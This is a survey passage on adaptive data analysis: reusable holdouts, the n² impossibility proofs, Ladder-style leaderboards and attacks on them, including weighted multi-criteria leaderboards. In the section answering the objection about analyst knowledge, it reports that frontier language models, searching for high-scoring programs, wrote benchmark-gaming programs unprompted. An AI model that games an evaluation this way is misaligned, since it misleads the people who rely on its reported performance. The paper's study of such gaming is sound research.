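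The Guess and Check method of Rogers and colleagues computes confidence intervals from the data instead of predicting the error in advance. The evaluator divides the data into a guess set and a holdout. Any mechanism, even one with no useful guarantee of its own, may use the guess set to propose an answer and an error margin. If the holdout score agrees closely enough, the method releases the proposal. Otherwise it releases a rounded holdout score, and later intervals become harder to certify. The proof works by counting possible transcripts, with failed checks taking the place of the improvements in the earlier argument.

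They tested the method with up to 40,000 queries. Queries at perfect-square positions were adaptive attacks, and the rest were random. Guess and Check with Gaussian noise answered roughly a hundred times as many queries as the best worst-case bound for that noise allowed. With about 2,000 items or more, it beat both using fresh items and rounding. In one run with 30,000 items, only 4 of 40,000 checks failed, and the certified margin was almost always less than twice the actual error. However, the margin started at 6 points and widened after each failure, up to a ceiling of 17.

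The certified intervals are valid for any analyst, but their width depends on how often the guesses fail. Only about 200 of the 40,000 queries were adaptive, and Rogers and colleagues tuned each mechanism to this pattern. An analyst who overfits more often would get wider intervals.

**Noise scaled to variance.** The Gaussian mechanism adds the same noise to every score, although the scores of very accurate models vary less. Feldman and Steinke scale the noise to the standard deviation measured on the holdout, with a small minimum so that it never vanishes. The usual privacy analysis no longer applies, so they use a weaker kind of stability that averages over the items instead of protecting each one. This stability limits the mutual information between the transcript and the holdout.

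With a million items and 10,000 queries, the theorem limits the expected largest error to about 4.2 points if all the models are near 50% accuracy, and to about 0.8 points if all are at 99%. These limits apply only to the average error, so the proof multiplies them by ten to get limits that hold with 90% confidence, which are about 42 and 8 points.

**Subsampling without added noise.** *Subsampling Suffices for Adaptive Data Analysis* also applies the subsampling from the previous section to accuracy scores. For each query, the mechanism draws v holdout items at random and returns the fraction that the model gets correct. The answers to k queries together have a mutual information with the holdout of at most 4kv/n nats (1 nat is about 1.44 bits). By the bound on expected overfitting from the previous section, a model chosen using these answers has an expected gap of at most √(2kv)/n. With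 v = 1/τ² items per query, the expected gap is at most τ if n is at least √(2k)/τ², so the required holdout size again grows as √k.

For 10,000 queries and τ = 0.1, this comes to 100 votes per query and about 14,000 items. These numbers bound only the expected gap, and an average of 100 votes can easily be off by 5 points through sampling alone. The full theorem, which covers all answers with high probability, needs more votes and more items, and leaves the constant unspecified. In practice, the mechanism is fast because it reads only a fraction of the holdout for each query. It is also flexible, because an analyst can stop drawing votes once the answer is clear enough and save the rest for later queries.

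### Charging adaptive users for fresh data

All these mechanisms eventually use up their holdout. *The Everlasting Database* (Woodworth, Feldman and colleagues, 2018) proposes a test server that can run indefinitely by charging for queries and using the proceeds to buy new items. The server has no way to identify users who adapt their queries to earlier answers, and a ban would be easy to evade with extra accounts, so it charges a high price only when a query exposes overfitting.

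The server holds two samples of equal size, S and T. For each query, it compares the model's scores on both. If they differ by at most half the tolerance, it returns the score on S plus Gaussian noise truncated at a quarter of the tolerance. Because the replies contain no scores from T, T remains a reliable check. If the scores differ by more, the server retires both samples and buys two new ones, each three times as large. It can publish the retired items as training data.

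The basic fee for the i-th query is 96/(τ²i) times the price of one item, so it falls steadily. A user whose query ends a round early also pays whatever the server still lacks for the new samples. With high probability, a user whose queries don't depend on earlier answers never ends a round early, and pays a total that grows only with log M for M queries. An adaptive user pays on the order of √M, apart from logarithmic factors. Both rates are close to the best possible. Users who share results count as one adaptive user for the price guarantee, but the answers stay accurate however they collude.

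The constants are again large. For 10,000 queries and a tolerance of 10 points, the guaranteed maximum is about 98,000 items for the non-adaptive user. For the adaptive user, the proof's bound at 95% confidence is about 11 billion items, while testing every model on fresh items would take 6.4 million. Woodworth and colleagues call their constants pessimistic and expect a tighter analysis to lower them.

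A user can also be charged the full amount at once, because the guarantee limits the user's total but not the price of any single query. In an alternative version based on Thresholdout, the server can state a maximum price for each query, but non-adaptive users pay more. Both versions assume that the server can always buy more items from the same population. Woodworth and colleagues did not measure what a slightly adaptive user would pay in practice, since there is no agreed description of how such a user behaves.

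## Impossibility proofs for adaptive queries

With added noise, a holdout of n items can support on the order of n² adaptive queries. Two papers show that no other practical mechanism can do much better for every analyst. Hardt and Ullman (2014), in *Preventing False Discovery in Interactive Data Analysis is Hard*, proved a limit of about n³ queries, and Steinke and Ullman (2014), in *Interactive Fingerprinting Codes and the Hardness of Preventing False Discovery*, lowered it to about n².

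### The theorem and its conditions

Both papers describe a game in which an analyst chooses a population, a mechanism receives n random items from it, and the analyst then asks adaptive queries. The mechanism must give answers close to the population values. Steinke and Ullman prove that no efficient mechanism can do this against every analyst for more than about n² queries.

"Efficient" means the time per answer grows no faster than some fixed power of n, of the number of bits d that describe an item, and of the length of the query. The proof also assumes that one-way functions exist. These are easy to compute but hard to invert, and almost all cryptography depends on them. Finally, the number of possible items, 2^d, must grow faster than any fixed power of n. If the holdout were much larger than the number of possible items, it would contain each in nearly the right proportion, and the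 plain holdout score would be accurate for every query.

The theorem rules out even very modest accuracy. A mechanism that always returns "50%" is never wrong by more than 50 percentage points, and Steinke and Ullman show that no efficient mechanism can reliably stay within 49.5.

### How the attack works

Suppose the population consists of 1,000 equally likely items, and the mechanism holds ten of them and reports exact scores. The analyst knows all 1,000 items and their labels, but not which ten are in the holdout.

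1. For each query, the analyst tosses a coin for every one of the 1,000 items and builds a model that is right on the items with heads and wrong on the others.
2. The mechanism returns the model's score on its ten items.
3. The analyst keeps a tally for each of the 1,000 items. After a score of 70%, every item that the model got right gains 0.2 and every other item loses 0.2. After a score of 40%, the items it got right lose 0.1 and the others gain 0.1.
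4. Each holdout item determines a tenth of the score, so its tally rises by 0.05 per query on average. After 640 queries, the holdout items have tallies of about 32 and the other items about 0, with a standard deviation of about 4 in both groups. A cut-off at 16 usually identifies all ten holdout items without a mistake.
5. The analyst submits a model that is wrong on these ten items and right on the other 990. It scores 0% on the holdout, but its accuracy on the population is 99%.

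A better reply rule would not help in the last step. The analyst can toss a coin to decide whether to submit this model or one that is wrong on every item. Both models have the same results on the holdout, so a mechanism that uses only those results can't distinguish 99% accuracy from 0%.

However, a different reply rule would defeat the earlier steps. Every coin-toss model is right on about half the population, so a mechanism that always replied "50%" would be accurate and reveal nothing. Hardt and Ullman therefore choose the queries with a *fingerprinting code*, which cryptographers developed to trace pirated films. The distributor marks each customer's copy with a different pattern. Even if several customers blend their copies, the distributor can use the code to identify at least one of them from the result. In the attack on a holdout, the possible items correspond to the customers, and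 the holdout items to those who blend their copies. The model's results on the items correspond to the marks, and the mechanism's replies to the blended copy.

In this code, the analyst varies the difficulty of the queries by drawing a success rate p at random for each one, often close to 0 or 1, and making the model right on each item with probability p. An accurate reply has to be high when p is near 1 and low when p is near 0. The mechanism can estimate p only from the holdout, so its replies have to correlate with the results on the holdout items. Steinke and Ullman weight the tallies so that an item outside the holdout gains nothing on average. They prove that, for any accurate mechanism, the holdout items together gain at least a constant amount per query.

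The n² limit arises because, after k queries, an average holdout item has a tally of about k/n, while the tallies of other items wander randomly and reach about √k. The average holdout tally exceeds the others once k is greater than about n².

An ordinary fingerprinting code is only guaranteed to identify one pirate, which here is a holdout item. Hardt and Ullman therefore run a new code of about n² queries for nearly every holdout item, for about n³ queries in total. Steinke and Ullman instead use an interactive code, which works like a distributor that checks pirated episodes of a television series as they appear and cancels the subscription of each pirate it identifies. Once the analyst identifies a holdout item, later queries treat it as neutral, so the replies have to depend on the remaining items. The analyst identifies all of them within about n² queries, and the mechanism then has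 no items left on which to base an accurate answer.

### The statistical and the computational part

Hardt and Ullman call a mechanism *natural* if its answers depend only on how the model does on the holdout items. Mechanisms that return exact, rounded or noisy scores are all natural. The impossibility proof for natural mechanisms requires no cryptographic assumption, and it holds however much computing time the mechanism has.

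Other mechanisms could exploit the submitted model itself. In the example, a mechanism could run each model on all 1,000 possible items and return the model's true accuracy. Both papers use encryption to prevent this. Each item in the population has its own secret key. The submitted model is a program that contains an encrypted result for each item, which it can decrypt only with that item's key. The mechanism has only the keys of its holdout items, so it would have to break the encryption to learn how the model performs on other items. An efficient mechanism can't do that if one-way functions exist.

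A mechanism with unlimited computing time could break ordinary encryption, but not if the keys are long enough. Steinke and Ullman show that keys of about n² bits are sufficient. With such keys, the n² limit applies to every mechanism, but each item must be at least as long as its key. Hardt and Ullman point out that real data can have items this long relative to their number, as in a genetic study that may cover a few hundred patients with a rare disease and millions of positions in the genome.

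### Inefficient mechanisms and a limited set of items

When items have fewer bits, a mechanism with unlimited computing time can answer far more queries. The best-known inefficient mechanism, *private multiplicative weights*, maintains an estimated probability for every possible item. It answers queries from this estimate as long as the answers roughly agree with the holdout, and corrects the estimate when they don't. According to Hardt and Ullman, it can answer about 2^(n/√d) adaptive queries, ignoring logarithmic factors in the exponent. For 100-bit items, however, it must track 2^100 (about 10^30) probabilities.

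For a tolerance of τ, this mechanism needs on the order of √d·log k/τ³ items. Earlier proofs showed only that every mechanism needs at least about log k/τ² items, and about √d/τ² once k exceeds d. They left open whether a better mechanism could avoid multiplying √d by log k. Lyu and Talwar (2024), in *Fingerprinting Codes Meet Geometry*, proved that the product is unavoidable. For mechanisms whose answers are close to both the holdout scores and the population values, their lower bound matches this mechanism's requirement up to a factor of log(1/τ). For mechanisms that are accurate only about the population, the bound is weaker by a factor of 1/τ.

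Lyu and Talwar's attack needs only about d rounds of adaptation, however many queries it uses. In each round, the analyst can send a large batch of queries and use the replies to prepare the next batch. Limiting how often an analyst sees results therefore does not prevent the attack unless the limit is very low.

### How closely the limits match what mechanisms achieve

For a fixed tolerance, Steinke and Ullman's theorem matches the √k rate of Gaussian noise. They also conclude that noise protects the privacy of every item up to about n² queries. Beyond that, any efficient mechanism whose answers stay close to the holdout scores lets an analyst reconstruct about 99% of the holdout.

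The bounds match less closely when the tolerance τ is small. Gaussian noise needs about √k/τ² items, while the lower bound for mechanisms that only need to be accurate on the population is about √k/τ. At a tolerance of one percentage point, these differ by a factor of 100. *Adaptive Data Analysis and Adversarial Robustness on Insertion-Deletion Streams* (2026) describes closing this gap as a central question of the field.

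Cohen, Kaplan and colleagues (2026) prove in *Is Randomness Necessary for Adaptive Data Analysis?* that an analyst with unlimited computing time can make any deterministic mechanism fail after about n queries, ignoring logarithmic factors. Two deterministic methods, rounding scores and dividing the holdout among the queries, support a number of queries proportional to n. Only a randomized mechanism could support substantially more against such an analyst.

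### The objection that the analyst knows too much

In these proofs, the analyst chooses the population and knows every secret key in it. Nissim, Stemmer and Tsfadia (2023) object in *Adaptive Data Analysis in a Balanced Adversarial Model* that someone with this knowledge has little reason to query a holdout. A researcher normally knows no more about the population than the evaluator does. The impossibility might therefore result from the analyst's unfair advantage rather than from adaptivity.

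To test this, they split the adversary into two algorithms that can't communicate. A *sampler* chooses the population and gives the mechanism its items, and an *analyst* asks the queries. Both algorithms are public, so the mechanism's designer can study them in advance. Nissim and colleagues call this a *balanced* adversary and prove that, with about n² queries, it still defeats every efficient mechanism.

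The proof replaces ordinary encryption with *identity-based encryption*, in which anyone with a single public key can encrypt a message for any numbered recipient, but only that recipient's secret key can decrypt it. Every item in the population contains a number, the secret key for that number and the public key. The analyst first asks for the public key one bit at a time, with queries such as "what fraction of items have a 1 as the first bit of the public key?" All items contain the same public key, so the true answer is 0% or 100%, and an accurate mechanism has to reveal the bit. The analyst can then encrypt a result for every item and carry out the original attack without knowing the secret keys.

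This requires the stronger assumption that public-key cryptography is possible. Nissim and colleagues show that any attack structured like the known ones needs this assumption, because such an attack by an efficient balanced adversary would itself give two strangers a way to agree on a secret over a public channel. No such method is safe from an eavesdropper with unlimited computing time, so the known attacks can't be adapted to show that a balanced adversary defeats mechanisms with unlimited computing time. It is an open question whether such a mechanism could answer exponentially many queries from a balanced adversary, for items of any length.

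| Mechanism | Analyst | Queries that suffice for failure | Main condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural | Knows the population | About n² | None on computing time |
| Efficient | Knows the population | About n² | One-way functions exist |
| Any | Knows the population | About n² | Items have at least about n² bits |
| Efficient | Balanced | About n² | Public-key cryptography is possible |
| Deterministic | Has unlimited computing time | About n | No randomness in the replies |

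The balanced model only partly resolves the objection, because the analyst no longer has inside knowledge but still behaves unlike any researcher, and no real test set consists of cryptographic keys. Nissim and colleagues acknowledge that such proofs often rely on unnatural distributions. They see the proofs as guidance for further research, for example into mechanisms that work on a well-behaved family of populations.

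Most evaluators use natural mechanisms, and the attack on those doesn't need encryption, so encryption matters less than this objection suggests. The attack does need models whose results on individual items the analyst can control. A human researcher is unlikely to build such models by accident, but an automated search might. *Gaming Without an Attacker* (2026) reports that frontier language models, when searching for high-scoring programs, wrote programs of this kind without being told to.

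### How to read a worst-case bound

The theorems show that no efficient mechanism can guarantee accurate answers to every analyst beyond about n² adaptive queries. Anyone who claims such a guarantee for an efficient mechanism must have restricted the analyst, the population or the kind of answer. The theorems don't show how often ordinary analysts overfit, because each proof needs only one analyst and one population for which the mechanism fails. A single inaccurate answer counts as failure, so failure doesn't imply that most answers are wrong or that the analyst ends up with a poor model.

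The limit also describes how the number of queries needed for the attack grows with the holdout size n, not an exact threshold. With the parameters in Steinke and Ullman's proof, the attack takes about 4 million times n² queries if every answer has to be accurate, or 4 trillion for a holdout of 1,000 items. A better-tuned attack would presumably need far fewer, but the theorem as proved doesn't rule out accurate answers to 10,000 queries on a holdout of that size. A run of 10,000 queries can still be unsafe, because the majority-vote attack on exact scores succeeds with far fewer than n² queries. Staying below n² helps only if the mechanism has its own guarantee for that number of queries.

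All these limits apply to mechanisms that must answer every query accurately. Hardt (2017) explains in *Climbing a shaky ladder* that a leaderboard avoids the n² limit if it has to be accurate only about the best model so far.

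## Proofs for leaderboards that report only improvements

Blum and Hardt defined formally what it means for a leaderboard to be accurate only about the best model so far. Let p_i be the population accuracy of the i-th submission and R_t the score on display after submission t. The *leaderboard error* over k submissions is

max over t ≤ k of |max(p_1, …, p_t) − R_t|.

If the leaderboard error is small, the displayed score is always close to the true accuracy of the best model submitted so far. This definition suits analysts who follow what Hardt and Recht call the leaderboard principle, caring only whether a new model improved on the previous best.

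The n² limit does not apply to a leaderboard that only has to report improvements, because the attack used to prove that limit depends on getting an informative reply to nearly every query. Such a leaderboard can leave the displayed score unchanged whenever a submission fails to beat the record. If each increase also has a minimum size, the displayed score can rise only a limited number of times between 0% and 100%.

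### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt's rule, the Ladder, has one parameter, a step size η.

1. The analyst submits a model, and the mechanism computes its holdout score.
2. If this score exceeds the displayed score by more than η, the mechanism rounds it to the nearest multiple of η and displays the result.
3. Otherwise the display stays the same.

The first submission always receives a score. The table shows six invented submissions with a step of 1 percentage point on a holdout of 1,000 items.

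| Submission | Holdout score (hidden) | Score needed for an update | Displayed score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.4% | any | 70% |
| 2 | 70.9% | above 71% | 70% |
| 3 | 64.2% | above 71% | 70% |
| 4 | 72.3% | above 71% | 72% |
| 5 | 72.8% | above 73% | 72% |
| 6 | 73.6% | above 73% | 74% |

The analyst gets the same reply to submissions 2 and 3, although one is half a point better than the first model and the other six points worse. Still, the displayed score is always within one point of the best holdout score so far.

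### Counting the possible histories

The proof counts transcripts, as in the earlier bounds on bits of feedback. Every update raises the displayed score by at least η, so there can be at most about 1/η updates. The position and new value of each update determine the whole transcript, so recording it takes roughly (1/η)·log₂(k/η) bits, however many submissions fail. By Hoeffding's inequality and the union bound, all submitted models then have holdout scores within about √(log(k/η)/(ηn)) of their population values.

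The display adds an error of up to η. A smaller step makes the display finer but allows more updates, and therefore more overfitting. The two errors balance when η is about (log k/n)^(1/3), and Blum and Hardt obtain a leaderboard error of order

(log(kn)/n)^(1/3).

Halving the error takes about eight times as many test items, compared with four times for models fixed in advance. There is also a proof that no rule can guarantee an error below about √(log k/n), even if the analyst never adapts.

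The Ladder needs far fewer test items than noisy scores do. For 10,000 adaptive submissions, a tolerance of 10 points and 95% confidence, an exact count of the histories puts the number at about 23,500, with a step of about 3 points. Gaussian noise needed 920,000 items under the same conditions, though it kept all 10,000 scores accurate. For a million submissions, the Ladder needs about 40,000 items. Most test sets are still too small for a tolerance of 1 point, which takes about 15 million items for 10,000 submissions.

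### The randomized version

Hardt's Shaky Ladder adds Laplace noise to each comparison with the best score so far and to each score it releases. Like Thresholdout, it uses the sparse-vector technique, so only updates to the leaderboard add to the privacy loss. Its leaderboard error is of order n^(−0.4), up to logarithmic factors.

The unusual exponent comes from balancing noise against overfitting. Let ε be the privacy loss from one update. The noise is then about 1/(εn), and the step must be at least that large, or the noise alone would cause updates. This allows about εn updates. Privacy losses accumulate with the square root of their number, so the overfitting is about ε·√(εn). The two are equal when ε = n^(−0.6), and both are then n^(−0.4).

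With this rate, halving the error takes 5.7 times as many items instead of eight, but the constants in Hardt's proof cancel the advantage at any realistic test-set size. In the example with 10,000 submissions and a tolerance of 10 points, the proof requires roughly 30 million items.

Hardt also shows why a better rate would be hard to prove. Suppose an analyst wants to use a very accurate leaderboard to answer an ordinary query, such as the accuracy of a model far below the record. The analyst combines the model with a known bonus, for instance by adding items whose answers are certain, and raises the bonus in small steps until the displayed score changes. Subtracting the bonus from that score gives the answer. Each query answered this way raises the record a little, so the number of queries is limited. Hardt proves that a leaderboard with error α/2 on 1/α² models can be used to answer about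 1/(3α) general adaptive queries to within α.

For α = n^(−0.4), that is about n^0.4 queries. The best general bound Hardt had, k^(1/4)/√n, gives the same error for this many queries, so any faster rate for leaderboards would improve on it. Hardt nonetheless conjectured in 2017 that the right rate for leaderboards is n^(−1/2).

The same argument shows that the noise is necessary for the better rate. According to Hardt, a rule can't beat n^(−1/3) if its released scores reliably stay within 1/(2√n) of the holdout scores. The corresponding attack is a modified majority vote. In the ordinary version, random guesses beat the record less and less often, so the analyst soon stops getting feedback. An analyst who knows the labels of some easy items can answer them wrongly at first and correct a few before each new guess, which gives every guess a fair chance of setting a record.

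In Hardt's simulations, much less noise than the theorem requires removed most of the bias from majority voting. The best setting was about three times the standard deviation of a random guess's score, or 4.7 points for 1,000 items.

### Choosing the step size

It is hard to choose one step size for a whole competition, because a large step leaves many teams tied and a small one lets the displayed scores overfit. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (Zheng, 2015) recommends setting the step size η equal to the error that the theorem allows for the given holdout. A team whose displayed score is more than two steps ahead of another's then probably has the better model. Zheng also simplifies the algorithm by dropping the separate comparison with η, since rounding the best score to a multiple of η already hides small gains.

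Blum and Hardt propose a parameter-free version that computes the step from the data. It calculates the standard deviation s of the item-by-item differences between the new model and the record holder, and updates only if the gain exceeds s/√n. This corresponds to a one-sided paired t-test at a significance level of about 0.15. With 4,000 items, if the two models differ in correctness on 200, the new model must lead by about 0.35 percentage points, or 14 items. If they differ on 2,000, it must lead by about 1.1 points, because chance alone could produce a larger gap.

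The test is only a heuristic. It assumes that the models don't depend on the holdout, and it does not correct for the many comparisons made during a competition. Zheng found an attack in which the attacker submits labels that are half ones and half zeros, then swaps a one and a zero in each new submission. If both labels were wrong before, the swap gains two items, but the test requires a gain of only √2, or about 1.4, items for submissions this similar. The attacker can therefore raise the score two items at a time. A fixed step of 1 point would block this on any holdout of more than 200 items.

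### Tests on attacks and on Kaggle submissions

Blum and Hardt tested the parameter-free version with the majority-vote attack on 4,000 public labels. They adapted the attack by taking the majority vote over only the guesses that set a record, since the other guesses reveal almost nothing. On average, about seven of 1,000 random guesses set a record when any improvement counts. The final score was no further from 50% than the best random guess would be by chance.

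Blum and Hardt then checked whether the Ladder would distort an ordinary competition. Kaggle gave them the submission files from its Photo Quality Prediction contest, in which 200 teams had made 1,830 submissions. The public leaderboard used 3,600 test items and the private one 8,400. They recomputed both leaderboards from the 1,785 files they could process. Within the top ten, the sixth and eighth entries on the private leaderboard swapped places, and the fifth to seventh on the public one changed order. These changes were too small to be meaningful. On the private data, only two of the other nine leading public submissions differed significantly from the first after a correction for multiple comparisons.

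This contest tested whether reporting only improvements is useful more than whether it prevents overfitting, because little overfitting had occurred under Kaggle's own rules. The leading submissions did slightly worse on the public items than on the private ones. The teams had also developed their models with Kaggle's full scores, so the recomputed rankings can't show whether they would have found equally good models with less feedback.

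### Small holdouts and repeated submissions

Biomedical competitions may have only a few hundred patients in total. Chaibub Neto, Hoff and colleagues (2016) found in *Reducing Overfitting in Challenge-Based Competitions* that the parameter-based form of the t-test rule, in which the organizer chooses the significance level, fails badly at this size. Their *step-forward attack* builds a regression model one variable at a time.

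1. The attacker submits a separate one-variable model for every available variable.
2. The last submission to change the display contains a variable that fits the holdout unusually well, so the attacker keeps this variable.
3. The attacker submits models that combine it with each remaining variable, again keeps the one behind the last change, and repeats the process.

Unlike random guesses, each round's submissions start from a model that already fits the holdout well, so new records remain easy to find. Chaibub Neto and colleagues simulated 120 cases with 1,000 variables unrelated to the outcome and used about a third of the cases for the leaderboard. After ten rounds, or nearly 10,000 submissions, the displayed squared error had fallen to about 0.4, while the expected error on new cases was about 1, the same as for always predicting the average. The attack also worked on brain-scan data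 from 628 people after the researchers shuffled the outcomes, although a stricter significance level reduced its effect.

The result doesn't contradict the Ladder's proof. The proof's guarantee is too weak to be useful with about 40 holdout cases, and it requires a bounded loss, whereas squared error has no upper limit.

Their remedy, *LadderBoot*, hides when an update happens. For every reply, it draws b bootstrap samples, each made by picking n holdout items at random with replacement, and releases the current best model's average score across them, so the reply fluctuates even when the best model has not changed. For a model with 70% accuracy on 1,000 items, the reply's standard deviation is about 0.5 points with b = 10 and 0.05 points with b = 1,000. In the simulations, b = 10 made the last update hard to locate, while b = 100 or 1,000 left it visible.

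LadderBoot reduced overfitting in every setting Chaibub Neto and colleagues tried, but no theorem establishes how many submissions are safe. An attacker can resubmit the same model many times and average the scores it returns until the noise disappears. Chaibub Neto and colleagues suggest rejecting identical or nearly identical submissions and limiting the number of submissions.

### Users with several accounts

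If a competition runs a separate Ladder for each team, a person with several accounts can collect more feedback. Zheng extends the counting proof to M accounts and obtains an error bound of order (M·log k/n)^(1/3), so eight accounts double the bound. Someone who opens a new account for each submission gets a score every time, so the Ladder then offers no more protection than an ordinary leaderboard.

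An attacker can still learn the answers when a leaderboard hides the scores and shows only exact ranks. Zheng describes an attacker who alternates between two accounts, changing one answer at a time. Whenever the new submission overtakes the other account, the change was correct, and the attacker can eventually get every answer right. Blum and Hardt suggest that the organizer run one Ladder for each position on the leaderboard instead of one for each team, which doesn't require knowing who owns which account.

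### Real gains that go unreported

The Ladder protects the displayed score by withholding information that an honest analyst could use. Suppose the step is 3 points, as in the example with 23,500 items, and an analyst has ten ideas that each add half a point. None changes the displayed score when tested separately, so an analyst who discards every idea without a reported gain makes no progress. An analyst who keeps them all must combine about seven before the displayed score changes, and if some ideas are harmful, the analyst can't tell which from the display.

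A smaller step would report more of these gains, but also more false ones. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (Allouah and Duchi, 2026) measured this trade-off on stored results from language-model benchmarks. An attacker submitted random rules for choosing which of two models answers each question, saw a score only when a rule set a new record, and combined the record-setting rules by majority vote. On HELM Capabilities, a set of five language-model tests, the attacker made 32,768 submissions per trial. With no minimum step, the combination ranked first on the reused items but not on held-out items in 56% of trials. A minimum gain of half a point reduced this to 8.4%. But larger steps could hide real improvements and make the displayed best score less accurate.

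Another approach is to release all the scores and correct the winner's afterwards. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) uses the bootstrap to estimate how much of the top score is due to luck. On random halves of 14 benchmarks, the correction reduced the average error of the top score from 2.38 points to 0.73. But developers could have tuned their models to both halves, so this test can't detect adaptive overfitting that affects the two halves equally.

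No published account seems to describe a benchmark or competition that used the Ladder or one of its variants in 2025 or 2026. Analysts may still follow a similar rule informally. Blum and Hardt point out that people who use a holdout only to check whether their latest model is well above the previous best are in effect simulating the Ladder, and offer this as one explanation for why heavy reuse sometimes does little harm. The explanation depends on analysts ignoring small differences in the scores they see, and ordinary leaderboards have no rule that makes them do so.

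## Proofs and attacks for scores on several criteria

The Ladder protects a leaderboard because few submissions can set a record in a single ranking. Many leaderboards now report several scores for each model, and users who weight them differently get different rankings. *Dynaboard* (2021) describes an evaluation platform where users choose how to weight metrics such as accuracy and robustness. Jung, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Who Defines "Best"?*, built a similar prototype for LMArena, a site where visitors compare two chatbots' answers and vote for one. About 30% of the prompts in the votes they analysed concern software development, so someone who needs help with fiction might give those prompts less weight. Allouah and Duchi calculated how many more test items a leaderboard needs to be accurate for all such users.

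### The weighted leaderboard

Suppose a benchmark measures d criteria. Each model has a *profile*, the list of its d error rates on the population. A *weighting* gives each criterion a weight of zero or more, and the weights add up to 1. A model's weighted score is the weighted average of its error rates, so lower scores are better.

In each round, the analyst, who represents both developers and users, submits a model and chooses a weighting of the criteria. The mechanism then estimates the best score that any model submitted so far achieves under that weighting. The analyst's choices of model and weighting may depend on all earlier estimates. The mechanism succeeds if, with high probability, every estimate is within ε of the population value.

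If the benchmark permits only one weighting, the task is the same as Blum and Hardt's single-score leaderboard, however many criteria go into the average. The difficulty comes from the number of rankings, since each weighting produces its own.

Some leaderboards publish the *Pareto frontier* instead of answering requests. A model is on the frontier if no other model is at least as good on every criterion and better on at least one. Users can compute the best score under any weighting from the profiles on the frontier, so publishing an accurate frontier takes at least as many test items as answering weighted requests. A frontier can mislead even without adaptive queries. *Mind the Gap* (2022), a paper on tuning models for several objectives, points out that configurations on the validation frontier may not be on the test frontier.

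### Frontier capacity

How much a weighted leaderboard reveals depends on how many submissions can take the lead in some ranking. Allouah and Duchi measure this with *frontier capacity*. The frontier capacity at margin γ is the length of the longest sequence of profiles in which each new profile beats every earlier one by at least γ under some permitted weighting.

Their example has two criteria and three profiles, submitted in the order shown.

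| Profile | Score with equal weights | Score with all weight on the second criterion |
|---|---|---|
| (0.1, 0.9) | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| (0.4, 0.4) | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| (0.9, 0.1) | 0.5 | 0.1 |

With equal weights, (0.4, 0.4) beats (0.1, 0.9) by 0.1. With all the weight on the second criterion, (0.9, 0.1) beats both its predecessors by at least 0.3. The sequence therefore meets the definition for a margin of 0.1. If the leaderboard allowed only equal weights, submitting (0.9, 0.1) would not change it.

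The capacity grows very quickly with the number of criteria. With 16 criteria, for example, there are 12,870 possible models that are always right on eight criteria and always wrong on the other eight. If a user divides the weight equally among the eight criteria one model gets right, that model has an error of 0%, while every other model fails on at least one of them and has an error of at least 12.5%. All 12,870 models can therefore take the lead by 12.5 points, in any order. In a single ranking, at most nine models in a row could do so, because the error can fall by 12.5 points only eight times.

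The margin in this example shrinks as the number of criteria grows. Allouah and Duchi avoid this by using an error-correcting code to select profiles that differ on a fixed share of the criteria. They prove that the capacity grows exponentially with d even at a fixed margin of about 2 points.

### From log k to √k

For a small fixed error and failure probability, Allouah and Duchi prove that the number of test items needed for k adaptive submissions has two regimes:

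- for any fixed number of criteria, it grows like log k;
- once d is at least a constant times log k, it grows like √k.

Between the two, the sample-size penalty for adaptivity grows exponentially with the number of criteria until it reaches √k. At that point, reporting only the best model no longer has an advantage, because the leaderboard needs as many items, up to a constant factor, as a mechanism that gives an accurate score for every submission.

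The lower bound comes from a reduction showing that an analyst can extract the answers to ordinary adaptive queries, such as the error rates of arbitrary models, from a weighted leaderboard.

1. Before the first query, the analyst chooses a sequence of profiles, each of which beats its predecessors by γ under a known weighting.
2. For query t, let a_t be the unknown error rate. The analyst takes the t-th profile, b_t, and submits a model whose error rate on every criterion is (1 − γ/2) times the value in b_t, plus (γ/2)·a_t. One can think of a model that copies the queried model on a small random share of the items.
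3. The analyst requests the weighting under which b_t leads. The unknown part can shift a score by at most γ/2, which is too little to cancel the lead, so the new model is the best so far whatever a_t is.
4. The leaderboard has to report this model's score. The analyst subtracts the known part and divides by γ/2 to get a_t.

With the 16 criteria above and a leaderboard accurate to within half a point, this procedure recovers each a_t to within 8 points. Hardt's similar argument for a single score yields far fewer answers because each answer raises the record, but with many weightings the analyst can use a new profile for every query.

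The number of answers is limited by the smaller of k and the frontier capacity M. Together with the general lower bound for adaptive queries, this shows that the leaderboard needs at least on the order of

log k + √min(k, M)

test items. M grows exponentially with d, so a number of criteria proportional to log k is enough to make it exceed k. In the example, 16 criteria cover 10,000 submissions, and by the same count 24 criteria cover a million.

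Two obvious restrictions don't remove this requirement. The first is to stop users from choosing weightings in response to the results, but the analyst in the reduction already uses a schedule of weightings written down in advance. The second is to hide the scores and name only an approximate winner. The analyst can then submit two models with the same underlying profile, one containing the unknown a_t and the other a known threshold, such as 50%. Older models can't win under the requested weighting, so the winner shows whether a_t is above or below the threshold, apart from a small error. The analyst repeats the comparison at a fresh profile with a new threshold and narrows the range for a_t by binary search. Each query takes a fixed number of comparisons for a given accuracy, so the required number of items still grows like √k.

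The theorem covers the worst benchmark design with d criteria, and it applies only to sufficiently small target errors. Allouah and Duchi don't calculate how small the error must be, so an evaluator can't use their result to work out how many items a particular ten-task benchmark needs.

### The Frontier Ladder

The same paper also gives a mechanism, the *Frontier Ladder*, that achieves the log k rate for a fixed number of criteria. It extends the idea of ignoring submissions that don't improve on the record, but the current request's weights alone aren't enough to determine whether a submission is an improvement. Suppose the mechanism has stored the profile (0, 1), and a model with profile (1, 0) arrives with a request that puts all the weight on the first criterion. The new model is worse under this weighting. If the mechanism discards it and the next user puts all the weight on the second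 criterion, the mechanism will report an error of 100%, although the discarded model has an error of 0%.

The Frontier Ladder therefore checks every permitted weighting.

1. It starts with a stored list that contains only the worst possible profile, with an error of 100% on every criterion.
2. When a model arrives, it computes the model's holdout profile and finds the weighting under which the model improves most on the stored list. If users may choose any weights, this is a linear program, which a computer can solve efficiently.
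3. It compares this improvement with a threshold of ε/20, using the sparse-vector technique to add noise to the comparison.
4. If the improvement passes, it adds Gaussian noise to each error rate in the profile and stores the result.
5. It answers the user's request with the best score on the stored list.

Every stored profile must have led some ranking by a margin, so the frontier capacity limits the length of the list. Let L be the smaller of this limit and k. Apart from logarithmic factors, the mechanism needs about (√(dL) + log k)/ε² items. It can also publish the stored list, which gives an accurate best score under all weightings at once. When the capacity exceeds the number of submissions, a simpler mechanism is better. It adds noise directly to the best score under the requested weighting and needs on the order of √k items.

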